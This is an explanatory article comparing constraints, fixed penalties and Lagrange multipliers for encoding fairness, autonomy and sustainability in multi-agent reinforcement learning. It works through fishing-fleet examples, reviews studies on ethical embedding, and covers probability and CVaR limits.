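# Fairness, autonomy and sustainability as constraints or as penalties in multi-agent reinforcement learning

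## Background: rewards, constraints and multipliers

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error how to collect as much reward as possible. Multi-agent reinforcement learning puts several agents in one environment, where each agent's actions affect the others. The agents might be cars at a junction, traders in a market or boats on one fishing ground. Besides high reward, designers often want other things, such as gains that are shared fairly, agents that leave one another free to choose (autonomy), or a shared resource that lasts (sustainability). The reward alone seldom captures these goals, so the designer has to write them into the learning problem. There are two common ways to do this, and they are closely related mathematically. One is to subtract a penalty from the reward. The other is to set a limit that the agents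 must respect even if they lose reward by doing so.

### One agent, then several

At each step an agent finds itself in a state, which describes whatever matters about the environment at that moment (how much fish is left, say, and where the boats are). It takes an action, receives a numerical reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. If the next state depends only on the current state and action, the whole arrangement is a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field. The agent's goal, as Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts it, is to choose the policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards. Where the process has no natural end, researchers usually discount later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1, and the quantity to maximise becomes the discounted return:

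J(π) = expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about 35% as much as the same reward now, and a reward of 1 at every step adds up to a return of 10.

A Markov game extends this model to several agents that act at the same time. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, define it by a set of agents, a state they all observe, a set of actions for each agent, the probability of each next state given the current state and all the agents' actions, a reward function for each agent, and a discount factor. Murphy traces the idea to the "stochastic games" that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953.

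A joint policy covers all the agents at once. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines it broadly, as any probability distribution over the agents' combined actions, and uses "product policy" for the special case in which each agent draws its own action separately. A plainer name for this case is "independent policies". Suppose a fishing ground can bear one boat a day and two owners have one boat each. If the owners share a coin toss, they can send out exactly one boat every day. If each owner tosses a separate coin, both boats go out on a quarter of the days and neither goes out on another quarter.

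Markov games also differ in who gets the reward. In a team, all agents receive the same reward. In a slightly looser version that Zhang and colleagues describe, each agent has its own reward and the group tries to maximise the average. Either way there is one return J to maximise, so if a single controller could choose everyone's actions, the problem would reduce to the one-agent case. The remaining difficulties are mostly practical. For example, Murphy points out that it can be hard to tell which agent's actions earned a shared reward.

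When each agent has its own reward, "maximise J" no longer has an obvious meaning, because there are as many returns as agents and each return depends on what all the agents do. The usual substitute is a Nash equilibrium, a joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing its own policy alone. An equilibrium need not be good for anybody. In Murphy's version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, two prisoners serve one year each if both stay silent and three years each if both accuse the other. Yet each does better by accusing, whatever the other does, so mutual accusation is the only equilibrium. Requirements of fairness or conservation probably matter most in settings like this, where the agents' own rewards lead them to an outcome that all of them like less. Learning is also harder when several agents learn at once, because each faces an environment that changes as the others change their policies.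 Zhang and colleagues note that this invalidates the assumption behind most convergence proofs for a single agent.

### Two ways to write a requirement

A learning algorithm can only work with a requirement that somebody has turned into a number. The number is a cost, c, which the environment reports at each step alongside the reward. It might be the tonnage of fish taken, or the gap between the best-paid and worst-paid agent, or a count of the times one agent blocks another's way. Adding up the costs over time, with the same discounting as for rewards, gives the expected total cost C(π) of a policy. The designer then has two problem statements to choose from:

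- Fixed penalty: maximise J(π) − wC(π), with a weight w chosen before training.
- Constraint: maximise J(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d, with a threshold d.

With a penalty, the designer chooses how much reward a unit of cost is worth and learns only after training how much cost the agents incur. A constraint lets the designer set the acceptable cost directly, but how much this limit reduces reward is also unknown until the agents are trained. Either form can include several requirements, each with its own cost and its own penalty weight or constraint threshold.

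*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) gives the constrained version as the standard formulation of safe reinforcement learning. As the survey states, this formulation assumes that some policy meets all the thresholds. A designer who sets a fairness threshold and a conservation threshold separately has no guarantee that any policy satisfies both. C is also an average over many runs, so a policy can satisfy C ≤ d and still far exceed d in some of them.

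### The multiplier

The bridge between the two forms is a device from the theory of optimisation, the Lagrangian. It folds the constraint into the objective with the help of a number λ ≥ 0, the multiplier:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(C(π) − d)

The bracket is the amount by which the cost exceeds the threshold. The second term subtracts from the return if the policy breaks the constraint and adds to it if the cost is below the threshold.

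The Lagrangian expands to J(π) − λC(π) + λd. Since λd does not depend on the policy, the best policy for a given λ is the one that maximises J − λC. An ordinary agent would learn this policy if its reward at each step were r − λc. Holding λ fixed therefore gives the fixed-penalty problem with w = λ. In the constrained problem, the designer instead chooses d, and λ must be determined from it.

The multiplier method chooses λ using g(λ), the highest value of L that any policy can reach at a given λ. This value is never below the best return available within the constraint, because the second term of L cannot be negative for a policy that respects the constraint. Every λ therefore gives an upper bound on that return, and the method looks for the λ that gives the lowest bound. In training, an algorithm does this in small "dual steps", raising λ while the cost is above the threshold and lowering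 it while the cost is below it. The duality gap is the difference between the lowest bound and the best return within the constraint. If the gap is zero, minimising g(λ) gives exactly that return.

For a single agent, the duality gap is zero under mild conditions. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves this for bounded rewards, provided that some policy meets every constraint with room to spare (Slater's condition). Returns are not a concave function of the policy, so the proof works with how often a policy visits each state and takes each action there. Any weighted average of two policies' frequencies is matched by some third policy, whose return and cost are the same weighted average of theirs. As a result, every optimal trade-off between return and cost can be reached with some λ. The argument assumes that the agent is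 free to use any policy.

### A fishing fleet

For example, suppose a fishing fleet chooses a common effort x between 0 (every boat in harbour) and 1 (every boat out all day). It earns 10x − 5x², so each extra bit of effort earns less than the one before, and it depletes the stock by 4x. The threshold on depletion is 2. The fleet makes only one decision, so J is the earnings and C is the depletion.

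Without the constraint, the fleet picks x = 1, earns 5 and depletes the stock by 4, twice what the threshold allows. The constraint 4x ≤ 2 caps x at 0.5. Earnings rise with x up to x = 1, so the best permitted effort is x = 0.5, which earns 3.75.

Now replace the limit with a price. The Lagrangian is 10x − 5x² − λ(4x − 2), and its slope in x is 10 − 10x − 4λ. Setting the slope to zero gives the fleet's best effort at each price:

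x = 1 − 0.4λ

Depletion is 4 − 1.6λ for λ up to 2.5, above which the fleet stays in harbour. It equals the threshold of 2 when λ = 1.25 and x = 0.5.

| Price λ | Best effort x | Earnings | Depletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 5.00 | 4.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | 4.80 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4.20 | 2.4 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 1.80 | 0.8 |
| 2.5 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0.0 |

The upper bound is g(λ) = 5 − 2λ + 0.8λ² for multipliers λ up to 2.5. Its minimum is 3.75, at λ = 1.25. This is also the most the fleet can earn within the threshold, so there is no duality gap here.

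The multiplier is a price in a fairly literal sense, since at λ = 1.25 the fleet pays 1.25 in earnings for every unit of depletion. At x = 0.5, a little more effort adds earnings at a rate of 5 and depletion at a rate of 4. The charge for that depletion is 4 × 1.25 = 5, so the fleet gains nothing by fishing slightly more or less. The multiplier also gives the value of a slightly looser limit. Raising the threshold from 2 to 2.1 lets the fleet go to x = 0.525 and earn about 3.87, a gain of roughly 0.12 for 0.1 of extra depletion, which is close to 1.25 per unit. (Obeying the limit also lowers the fleet's total earnings by 1.25, from 5 to 3.75, but this match with λ is a coincidence.) If the threshold were 5, full effort would already satisfy it and the multiplier would be zero. Kushwaha and colleagues interpret the multiplier in the same way, taking a high λ at the optimum to mean that the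 agent gives up a lot of reward to reduce the corresponding cost.

A fixed penalty of w = 1.25 would produce the same fleet behaviour as imposing the limit. With w = 1, depletion would exceed the threshold by 20%, and with w = 2, the fleet would earn less than half of what the limit permits.

Even the right multiplier does not always determine the behaviour. The fleet's curved earnings guarantee a single best effort for each multiplier. Suppose instead that the fleet either goes out, earning 5 and depleting the stock by 4, or stays in, earning and depleting nothing. If it goes out with probability x, its expected earnings are 5x and the expected depletion is 4x, so under a threshold of 2 the best policy is to go out with probability 0.5. The right multiplier is again 1.25, but the penalty for a trip is then 5, which cancels its earnings. Every value of x is therefore equally good, and the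 penalised reward does not single out 0.5. With any lower multiplier the fleet always goes out, and with any higher one it never does. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* makes the general point that when every good policy within the constraints has to randomise, solving the penalised problem with the optimal multipliers may return a policy that is wrong for the constrained problem. The post presents this as an objection to Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis", which holds that a single reward signal is enough to express any goal.

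### Where the two forms come from

The constrained formulation is older than its use for ethics or safety in learning systems. Kushwaha and colleagues, like most of the field, credit the constrained Markov decision process to Eitan Altman's 1999 work, which is better read as the standard reference than as the origin of the idea. Altman (1998) had already examined the Lagrangian approach to such problems and a related linear programme, building on an earlier programme for finding optimal policies. The blog post takes several basic facts from Altman's book. An optimal policy may need to randomise, and which policy is best can depend on the starting state, but a policy need not depend on the past beyond the current state. With finitely many states and a known model, the whole problem becomes a linear programme. Paternain and colleagues list later applications in electric grids, networking, robotics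 and finance. The original theory has one decision-maker, and its extension to many is still at an early stage.

Machine ethics, the study of how to make autonomous systems behave ethically, adopted these tools later. In *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched seven databases for work published before January 2024 and narrowed 605 results to a few dozen papers (62 according to their introduction, 48 according to their description of the method). They found that such work had risen steadily since 2020, with a peak in 2023. They also identified recurring patterns among the many papers that put ethics into the reward or objective. Often the ethical signal is a second reward alongside the one for profit or efficiency, which makes the problem multi-objective. In other papers ethics is a constraint, and good behaviour earns no extra reward.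 Another theme is the benefit of a group of agents, usually in tasks about sharing resources equitably.

The extra-reward approach is much more common. The review lists 22 papers that modify the reward function, and it classes 13 as multi-objective reinforcement learning and 3 as constrained or safe. These labels are only a rough guide, because not every multi-objective method fixes its weights in advance, and the reviewers note that in some work with constraints, unethical behaviour only incurred a penalty. Papers in this literature may therefore use the term "constraint" without setting a threshold.

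The counts also don't show which form works better. According to Vishwanath and colleagues, research teams seldom used the same test settings, and they generally compared an ethical agent with one that had no ethical component, not with one built on a rival approach. Equitable sharing among several agents was the only family of examples that saw much use. The reviewers advise the field to treat it as established that constrained, multi-objective and safe reinforcement learning can produce much ethical behaviour, and to work on how to express ethics as objectives and constraints.

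## Choosing between a constraint and a fixed penalty

*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes the most direct case for constraints. It is about deep learning in general, and none of its experiments involves several agents or reinforcement learning. Its argument covers only requirements that nobody is willing to trade away, and it criticises only fixed penalties on the whole of a cost. It gives three reasons to prefer a constraint. First, there may be no penalty weight that produces the constrained solution. Second, where such a weight exists, finding it can take many training runs. Third, a weight lets people relax a requirement without anyone noticing.

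### When no weight gives the right answer

They illustrate the first reason with a small example. The problem is to choose x between 0 and π/2 to minimise cos x, subject to sin x ≤ ε, where ε lies strictly between 0 and 1. As x grows, cos x falls from 1 to 0 and sin x rises from 0 to 1, so reducing cos x always increases sin x. The best choice is therefore the largest permitted x, which is arcsin ε. For ε = 0.5, this is π/6, or about 0.52, and cos x is about 0.87.

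The fixed-penalty version is to minimise cos x + c sin x for some weight c ≥ 0. Plotted against x, this sum is an arch, so its lowest point is always at one of the two ends. It equals 1 at x = 0 and c at x = π/2, which leaves three cases:

- If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where the cost is 1 and breaks the limit.
- If c is above 1, the minimum is at 0. The cost is then 0, but the objective has its worst value.
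- If c is exactly 1, the two ends tie.

No penalty weight gives π/6 as the solution. The Lagrange multiplier at the constrained solution is ε/√(1 − ε²), about 0.58 here. If it is used as the weight, the penalized loss is highest at π/6, making it the worst choice available.

This cannot happen if the objective and the cost are both convex (bowl-shaped) functions of x. Ramirez and colleagues prove that the constrained solution then minimises the weighted sum at the right weight. The fishing fleet is a problem of this kind, with the signs reversed because it maximises. Neural networks are not convex in their parameters, so a designer cannot count on such a weight existing. Checking is also hard, because it requires knowing the trade-off between objective and cost near the threshold, which is roughly what the designer would learn by solving the constrained problem. However, Ramirez and colleagues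 demonstrate the failure only on the one-variable problem, and do not show a trained network for which every weight fails.

The plain multiplier method fails on the example too. With ordinary dual steps, x either oscillates around the solution or gets stuck at one end of its range. With the multiplier's movements damped, the method found the right x at all eight thresholds tested, from 0.1 to 0.8.

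The example also leaves out that a reinforcement learning agent can randomise. Suppose the limit applies to the average cost, and the agent picks π/2 with probability ε and 0 otherwise. Its expected cost is ε and its expected objective is 1 − ε. For ε = 0.5 the expected objective is 0.5, much better than the 0.87 of the best fixed x. Both 0 and π/2 are optimal at c = 1, so this mixture is too. A suitable weight therefore exists once the agent may randomise. But every other mixture of 0 and π/2 scores equally well at that weight, including the ones that break the limit.

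### A right weight that leaves the choice open

Much the same is true of single-agent problems in general. Paternain and colleagues conclude from the zero duality gap that penalty weights and constraint thresholds trace out the same Pareto front, the set of outcomes in which return cannot rise without some cost rising too.

In practice the policy is a neural network with a limited range, so the authors extend the result to networks that can approximate every policy closely. If the network's action probabilities can come within a total difference of δ in every state, the frequencies with which it visits states and takes actions differ from the ideal ones by at most δ/(1 − γ). That is 10δ for a discount factor of 0.9 and 100δ for 0.99, so tasks with a longer horizon need a better approximation. For one agent with a flexible enough policy, then, the claim that no weight corresponds to the constrained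 solution is mostly wrong. (Several agents that act independently can face a duality gap.)

A weaker version of the claim holds. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that monitors two regions, R1 and R2, from a base, R0. From the base it must move to one of the regions, and from a region it can stay or return to the base. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. The solution is to choose between the two available moves with equal probability at every step, so that the agent spends exactly a third of its time in each place.

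These requirements are minimums, so the weights act as bonuses. Each step earns 1 at the base, λ₁ in R1 and λ₂ in R2. If both bonuses are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can, which is half the time. This leaves too little time for R1 and R2, which need a third each. If λ₁ is above 1 and larger than λ₂, the agent stays in R1 permanently. The correct multipliers are both exactly 1, but then every step earns the same, so every policy is optimal. The agent therefore has no reason to prefer the coin-tossing policy to one that shuttles between the base and R1 and never visits R2.

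Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that every solution of the constrained problem is also optimal for the penalised problem at the optimal multipliers. The reverse holds only when the penalised problem has a single optimal policy. They expect ties between optimal policies to be widespread, because a penalised problem always has at least one optimal policy that does not randomise, while constrained problems often require randomising.

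Ties also affect the multiplier method. In the monitoring task, the multipliers drift up and down around 1, and the agent switches between staying in a region and leaving it immediately. Its time in each region meets the requirements on average over the whole run, but no single policy along the way does, so a designer who stops training and deploys the latest policy may do no better than with a fixed weight. The proposed remedy is to include the current multipliers in the agent's state and to keep running the dual steps after training. Each multiplier then tracks how far the agent has fallen behind on one requirement. In a test on a map with four regions that required 20%, 15%, 10% and 5% of the agent's time, all 100 runs met every requirement. The theoretical advantage of constraints for a single agent therefore depends on using an algorithm that can handle ties.

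### The cost of finding a weight

The second, more practical reason is that tuning a fixed penalty can require repeated retraining. Ramirez and colleagues trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits while keeping at most 50% of its connections active. They put a fixed penalty on the share of active connections and searched for the right penalty weight by bisection, retraining the network for each weight they tried.

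| Run | Penalty weight | Active connections | Training accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 84.5% | 99.97% |
| 2 | 1 | 25.3% | 99.97% |
| 3 | 0.0316 | 68.1% | 99.96% |
| 4 | 0.178 | 54.2% | 100.00% |
| 5 | 0.422 | 39.0% | 100.00% |
| 6 | 0.274 | 46.9% | 99.99% |
| 7 | 0.221 | 50.5% | 99.99% |

They stopped at the seventh run because it came within one percentage point of the target, but that network breaks the limit, while the one from run 6 respects it. The accuracy column also weakens the example. They comment that too high a weight can hurt performance, but it hardly did here, because the second run already satisfied the limit with an accuracy of 99.97%. The table does show how hard it is to guess the effect of a weight in advance. At the roughly eight minutes per run that they measured for this kind of training, seven runs take almost an hour. Adjusting a multiplier added less than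 2% to the time of a run, and they cite earlier work in which a constrained method solved the same problem in one run.

A second experiment gives better evidence that a wrong weight does harm. A simple classifier had to assign an average probability of at least 70% to one of two classes. The authors tried the same 20 numbers, from 0 to 100, first as fixed weights and then as step sizes for the multiplier. None of the weights hit the target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, and the next one up, 2.15, overshot to 75%, with an accuracy of 74%. The multiplier method reached 70% with 15 of the 20 step sizes, at an accuracy of 84%. In all but the slowest of these runs, the multiplier settled at 1.83. The authors concede that a finer search between 1 and 2.15 may well have found a good weight. The comparison is also a little unequal, because many step sizes should work when the step size only determines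 how fast the multiplier reaches its final value. But the authors' point is more or less that a poor weight changes the problem being solved, while a poor step size just delays the solution.

In the fishing fleet, the right weight is 1.25, and depletion at weight w is 4 − 1.6w. An error of 20% in the weight changes depletion by 20%:

| Weight | Effort | Earnings | Depletion (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
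| 1.0 | 0.6 | 4.20 | 2.4 |
| 1.25 | 0.5 | 3.75 | 2.0 |
| 1.5 | 0.4 | 3.20 | 1.6 |

Suppose the designer has found the right weight, 1.25, and then the price of fish doubles. Earnings become 20x − 10x². If the weight stays the same, the fleet's best effort rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and depletion rises to 3, which is 50% more than the designer wanted. The designer would have to double the weight, to 2.5, to restore the old behaviour. A depletion threshold of 2 would not need to change, because the best effort within it is still 0.5.

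The threshold stays suitable only under changes like the price rise. If a disease halved the fish stock, a limit of 2 might be far too generous, and someone would have to notice and lower it. If the designer regards fish in the sea as one good among others, it also makes sense to catch more when fish are worth more. With the fixed weight, this happens automatically, whereas under the constraint the price rise increases forgone earnings from 1.25 to 2.5.

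Each added requirement enlarges the search for penalty weights. Ramirez and colleagues point out that the weights interact and have to be set jointly. With fairness, autonomy and sustainability in one objective, trying every combination of seven values per weight would take 343 training runs, though a sensible search would need fewer. Constraint thresholds can also conflict with one another, but each can be interpreted separately, in the units of the cost it limits.

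### Whether a weight hides concessions

The third reason is accountability. A threshold commits the designer to a claim about the finished system that others can check, and anyone who relaxes it has to change a published number. Lowering a penalty weight has the same effect on behaviour but can pass for routine tuning. Ramirez and colleagues imagine a classifier that is supposed to have no fairness gap. Its developers accept a small gap to improve accuracy, evaluate the system on accuracy alone, and never report the gap.

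They offer no evidence of how often this happens, and the problem seems to come more from reporting habits than from the penalty itself. When they searched for a sparsity weight, they stated a target of 50% at the start and compared every run with it. A team that uses a fixed penalty can do the same by publishing the level it requires and the level it measures. A team that uses a constraint can still choose a loose threshold after seeing what the agents achieve, without disclosing it. The advantage of a constraint is that training cannot start until somebody has written down a threshold, and a reviewer can then ask where it came from. For fairness or autonomy, this may matter more than the reduction in training runs, because people outside the development team have a stake in the level.

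### Where a penalty is the better choice

Ramirez and colleagues advise designers to decide first whether they have a requirement or a preference. If more fairness is always somewhat better and no particular level separates acceptable from unacceptable, any threshold would be arbitrary, and they recommend penalties or multi-objective methods instead. Some requirements can be enforced directly and don't have to be learned. For example, if a port authority can keep boats in harbour once the fleet has used up its permitted effort, the fleet will stay within the limit from the start of training.

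Constraints are also a problem when no policy can satisfy all of them. Suppose the fleet must earn at least 4 to pay its crews and must also keep depletion at or below 2. Earning 4 takes an effort of about 0.55, which depletes the stock by 2.2, so no policy meets both constraints, and dual steps would increase the multipliers indefinitely. Ramirez and colleagues regard a multiplier that never stops growing as a useful warning, and at the design stage it probably is. A fixed penalty gives no such warning but still produces a compromise, which may be preferable for a system that has to act anyway.

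Their criticism does not apply to violation penalties, which penalize only the part of a cost above its threshold. For the fleet, the objective would be 10x − 5x² − k × max(0, 4x − 2). Up to an effort of 0.5 there is no penalty, and earnings rise with effort. Just above 0.5, extra effort adds earnings at a rate of 5 and penalties at a rate of 4k, so any k of at least 1.25 keeps the fleet at exactly 0.5. The designer no longer has to find the exact weight, only one that is high enough. For example, k = 3 would still work if the price of fish doubled.

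A violation penalty solves even the cosine example. With a limit of ε = 0.5 and a penalty of k(sin x − 0.5) above it, the minimum is at π/6 whenever k exceeds about 1.73. But this penalty reintroduces a threshold, so it is closer to a constraint than to an ordinary penalty.

The method is harder to apply in reinforcement learning, where the threshold usually applies to an expected total, because an agent cannot tell from a single step whether that total is too high. Charging for each day's excess would be easier, but it would be a different requirement. In the version of the example where the fleet either goes out for the day or stays in harbour, the limit on average depletion lets it go out half the time. If the fleet is instead charged k for each unit of depletion above 2 on any one day, each trip earns 5 and costs 2k in charges, so the fleet always goes out if k is below 2.5 and never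 does if k is above 2.5.

### Ethical embedding

A proof covering several agents also supports fixed penalties. *A Structural Solution to Sequential Moral Dilemmas* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2020) starts from a Markov game and a moral value, described by a set of norms, each with a punishment for breaking it, and a score for praiseworthy actions. A policy is "ethically aligned" if it never breaks a norm and collects as much praise as possible. The paper proves that if the designer adds suitable amounts of punishment and praise to each agent's own reward, every Nash equilibrium of the new game is ethically aligned. Later work calls this procedure "ethical embedding".

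The proof requires two conditions. First, at least one ethically aligned joint policy must exist, so that the agents can satisfy the norms. Second, from the starting state, each agent's best ethical response must do better in the least favourable case, when the others behave in the way that is worst for that agent, than its best unethical policy does in the most favourable case.

Taken literally, the second condition is too strict for agents that randomise. An agent that breaks a norm once in a million steps counts as unethical, but in favourable circumstances it earns almost as much as an ethical agent, and usually more than an ethical agent in bad circumstances. The paper also gives a weaker condition that avoids this problem and is enough for the result. It requires that, whatever the other agents do, every unethical policy earns less than some ethical one.

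Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the method on a game in which two agents walk down a street and a piece of garbage blocks one of them. That agent can shove the garbage aside, possibly hitting the other agent, or take longer and push it to a wastebasket. If both agents are careless, each has an expected return of 5.45. If both are civil, each gets 5.30. If only one is civil, it gets 4.37 and the careless one gets 6.38. An agent therefore gets a higher return by being careless whatever the other does, so mutual carelessness is the equilibrium. The researchers then added a punishment of 10 for throwing garbage at the other agent and a reward of 10 for using the wastebasket. After training, the garbage ended up in the wastebasket in every test episode, compared with 13% before. The share of episodes in which an agent was hurt fell from 63% to zero, and the average trip lengthened from 3.68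 to 4.08 steps. The punishment alone also eliminated the injuries, but only 45% of the garbage reached the wastebasket.

This result is compatible with the failures of weighting described earlier, because ethical alignment is an extreme, with no violations and the most praise possible. Large weights are good at reaching extremes. In the cosine example, every weight above 1 reduces the cost to zero, and in the fishing example, every weight of 2.5 or more keeps the boats in harbour. Weights are unreliable for intermediate levels, such as a third of the time in each region or half the depletion. A large fixed penalty therefore suits a rule like "never throw garbage at anyone" much better than a limit like "deplete the stock by no more than 2".

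The guarantee applies to equilibria, and the agents still have to learn one. The paper also warns that checking its inequality can be computationally expensive in larger games. *Designing ethical environments using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, says that existing embedding methods rely on strict assumptions, such as agents that observe the full state and learn optimally. Its own method drops these assumptions but also loses the guarantee. The method first trains a reference policy that puts the ethical objective before the agents' individual ones. It then searches for the smallest weight on the ethical reward that makes this policy preferable, assuming a large enough weight exists. It looks for the smallest weight partly because too large a weight can keep agents from learning their own tasks. The weight therefore still has to be tuned,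 although an algorithm now does this, and the first stage itself uses Lagrange multipliers.

Mayoral-Macau and colleagues have a good reason to want a fixed weight at the end, because the designer of an environment often doesn't control how other people train the agents that enter it. A multiplier requires someone to run the dual steps during training, whereas a reward function with the weight built in works with ordinary learning algorithms.

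### Side constraints and the reward hypothesis

Moral philosophers have long debated a similar choice. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick treats rights as "side constraints", which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. He contrasts this with making it a goal to minimise the total violation of rights. In his example, a mob will violate many people's rights unless someone punishes a person known to be innocent. Punishing that person may be right if the goal is to minimise total violations, but side constraints forbid it.

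A fixed penalty on violations belongs with the view that Nozick rejects. A constraint on the expected total of violations is closer to that view than the word "constraint" suggests. If the threshold is above zero, some violations are acceptable, and an agent may commit one violation to prevent several others as long as the total stays within the limit. To get something like a side constraint, the designer would have to count against each agent only the violations it commits itself and set the threshold at zero. Nozick left open whether side constraints must hold even when the alternative is a catastrophe, and a designer who calls a requirement non-negotiable has to decide this too.

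Csaba Szepesvári's objection to the reward hypothesis, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, applies when the designer starts from constraints and keeps the same states and actions. He compares an agent facing the optimal multipliers to a rock-paper-scissors player whose opponent chooses at random. Every strategy has the same expected winnings against that opponent, but only random play is safe if the opponent can adapt. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues propose adding the multipliers to the state, which avoids the objection because training the agent is then an ordinary problem with a single reward.

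Szepesvári is more sympathetic to the hypothesis as advice to researchers, because an algorithm that adjusts the multipliers can rely mostly on methods for a single reward. He also sees a practical obstacle to the randomised policies that constraints often require. People may not accept that chance decides how a system treats them, and such a system is harder to explain and to hold accountable. But ruling out randomisation can sharply reduce the achievable return, and even checking whether any non-random policy meets the thresholds is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient on all large problems. With n constraints and finitely many states, however, some optimal policy randomises in at most n states.

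## Deciding how strictly a constraint must hold

The constraint C(π) ≤ d limits the average total cost per episode, where an episode is one run of the environment from start to finish, such as a fishing season. Suppose d is 1. One policy has a cost of exactly 1 in every episode, while another has a cost of 0 in 95% of episodes and 20 in the other 5%. Both average 1, so both satisfy the constraint. The multiplier method penalizes them equally because the Lagrangian contains only the mean cost. A designer may call this constraint "hard" because extra reward cannot justify violating it, but it still allows one episode in twenty to reach 20 times the threshold.

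If costs are never negative, the mean does give some protection. With a mean of 1, at most 5% of episodes can cost 20 or more, and at most 1% can cost 100 or more. Designers who need more than this have several other forms to choose from, running roughly from loose to strict:

| Form | Formula | A requirement it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Average | expected total cost ≤ d | Even shares of the catch over many seasons |
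| Probability bound | P(total cost > d) ≤ δ | Few seasons in which some boat catches nothing |
| Every episode | total cost ≤ d in each episode | An annual catch quota |
| Every state | h(sₜ) ≥ 0 at each step t, where h is the safety margin in state sₜ | A minimum stock, below which the fish cannot recover |
| Priority order | minimise C₁, then C₂ among the policies that minimise C₁, and so on | Duties of unequal rank that may conflict |
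| Removed actions | choose only from the permitted actions in state s | A ban on fishing inside a reserve |

### Bounding the probability of a violation

In the example, the steady policy satisfies a probability bound with δ = 0.01 and the erratic one does not. *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang, 2023) shows how to get such a bound from the multiplier method. The paper's motivating case is a group of buildings that share a grid connection. Each building's agent minimises its own energy bill, and together the agents must keep the voltage at the connection within limits. A function C(x) is positive if the state x is unsafe and negative if x is safe with some margin.

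The usual method subtracts λC(x) from every agent's reward at each step. Tabas and colleagues show that if training converges, the discounted average of C(x) is at most zero. They consider this a weak notion of safety, since the mean of a distribution does not generally reveal its tails. The guarantee is weaker here than in the example above because C can be negative, so many hours of safe voltage can offset a dangerous spike. In a preprint, they warn that controlling the mean allows infinitely many violations of any severity.

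Their remedy keeps the algorithm and changes the penalty. In place of C(x), they use

1[C(x) ≥ α] − δ

where the first term is 1 if the state violates the constraint by at least α, and 0 otherwise. With δ = 0.1, each agent pays 0.9λ at a violating step and receives 0.1λ at any other step. These amounts balance when 10% of steps are violations, so the multiplier rises if the agents violate the constraint more often than that. The method still controls only an average, but the average of a quantity that is either 0 or 1 is a probability.

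This probability is measured over steps, with early steps weighted more because of discounting, which is why Tabas and colleagues call the guarantee "near-term". The guarantee can be much weaker than a bound on the share of episodes with a violation. If agents violate a constraint in a random 10% of steps, about 88% of 20-step episodes contain at least one violation. To limit the share of bad episodes, the designer could assign a cost of 1 at the end of each episode whose total cost exceeds d. The agents would then get their feedback late, and for a small δ they would seldom see a violation to learn from.

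A probability bound also ignores severity. If the erratic policy's bad episodes cost 2,000 instead of 20, it would satisfy or break the bound exactly as before. For requirements where the size of a violation matters, Tabas and colleagues propose a second penalty, max(0, C(x) − α) − δ. This is a violation penalty weighted by a multiplier. It limits the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average cost in the worst cases. Over the worst 5% of episodes, the CVaR is 1 for the steady policy and 20 for the erratic one. If the worst cases are a share 1 − β of the total, the new penalty guarantees

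CVaR ≤ α + δ/(1 − β)

For example, α = 1, δ = 0.05 and β = 0.9 give a limit of 1.5. The bound is tight only if α equals the cost that the agents exceed in a fraction 1 − β of cases. Nobody knows this cost before training, so Tabas and colleagues estimated it from a preliminary run with α = 0.

Tabas and colleagues tested both penalties on two simulated agents whose targets lay outside the safe region, with five training runs per method. The 0-or-1 penalty brought the agents to a safe policy faster than the original penalty did. In the CVaR test, the new penalty brought the bound to its target, while the original made the agents too cautious, with low risk but less reward. The plain average was therefore a poor way to control the tail, though in this test it did not produce the disasters that the theory permits. The test also did not settle how a shared constraint affects individual agents,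 and they note that some might bear more of the burden of satisfying it than others.

### A limit for every episode

Each day, the fleet in this example either goes out, earning 5 and depleting the stock by 4, or stays in harbour. Total depletion over a ten-day season is limited to 20, which allows five trips. A fleet that tosses a coin each morning to decide makes five trips on average and so meets the average constraint, but it makes six or more in about 38% of seasons. If it instead goes out every day until it has made five trips, it never breaks the limit and earns 25 every season. The stricter constraint doesn't reduce average earnings here, but it requires the agent's state to include the running total.

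A limit that must never be exceeded lowers returns when agents cannot predict how much of it each action will use. Suppose a trip depletes the stock by 0 or 8 with equal probability. The average is still 4, so a limit of 20 on average depletion allows five trips. To be sure of staying within 20, the fleet must stop once it has used 16, because another trip might use 8 more. It then makes just under four trips on average and earns about 20. A strict limit suits catch quotas, since the authorities set them for the season and someone already counts the catch.

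### A limit for every state

Some harms, such as the collapse of a fish stock, are unacceptable at any moment, even if the average over the year is good. If the cost is never negative, the designer could rule out every violation of positive probability by setting the threshold on the average cost to zero. But then no policy can keep the average cost strictly below the threshold, so Paternain and colleagues' proof of zero duality gap no longer applies. Dual steps also never lower the multiplier, because the cost never falls below its threshold.

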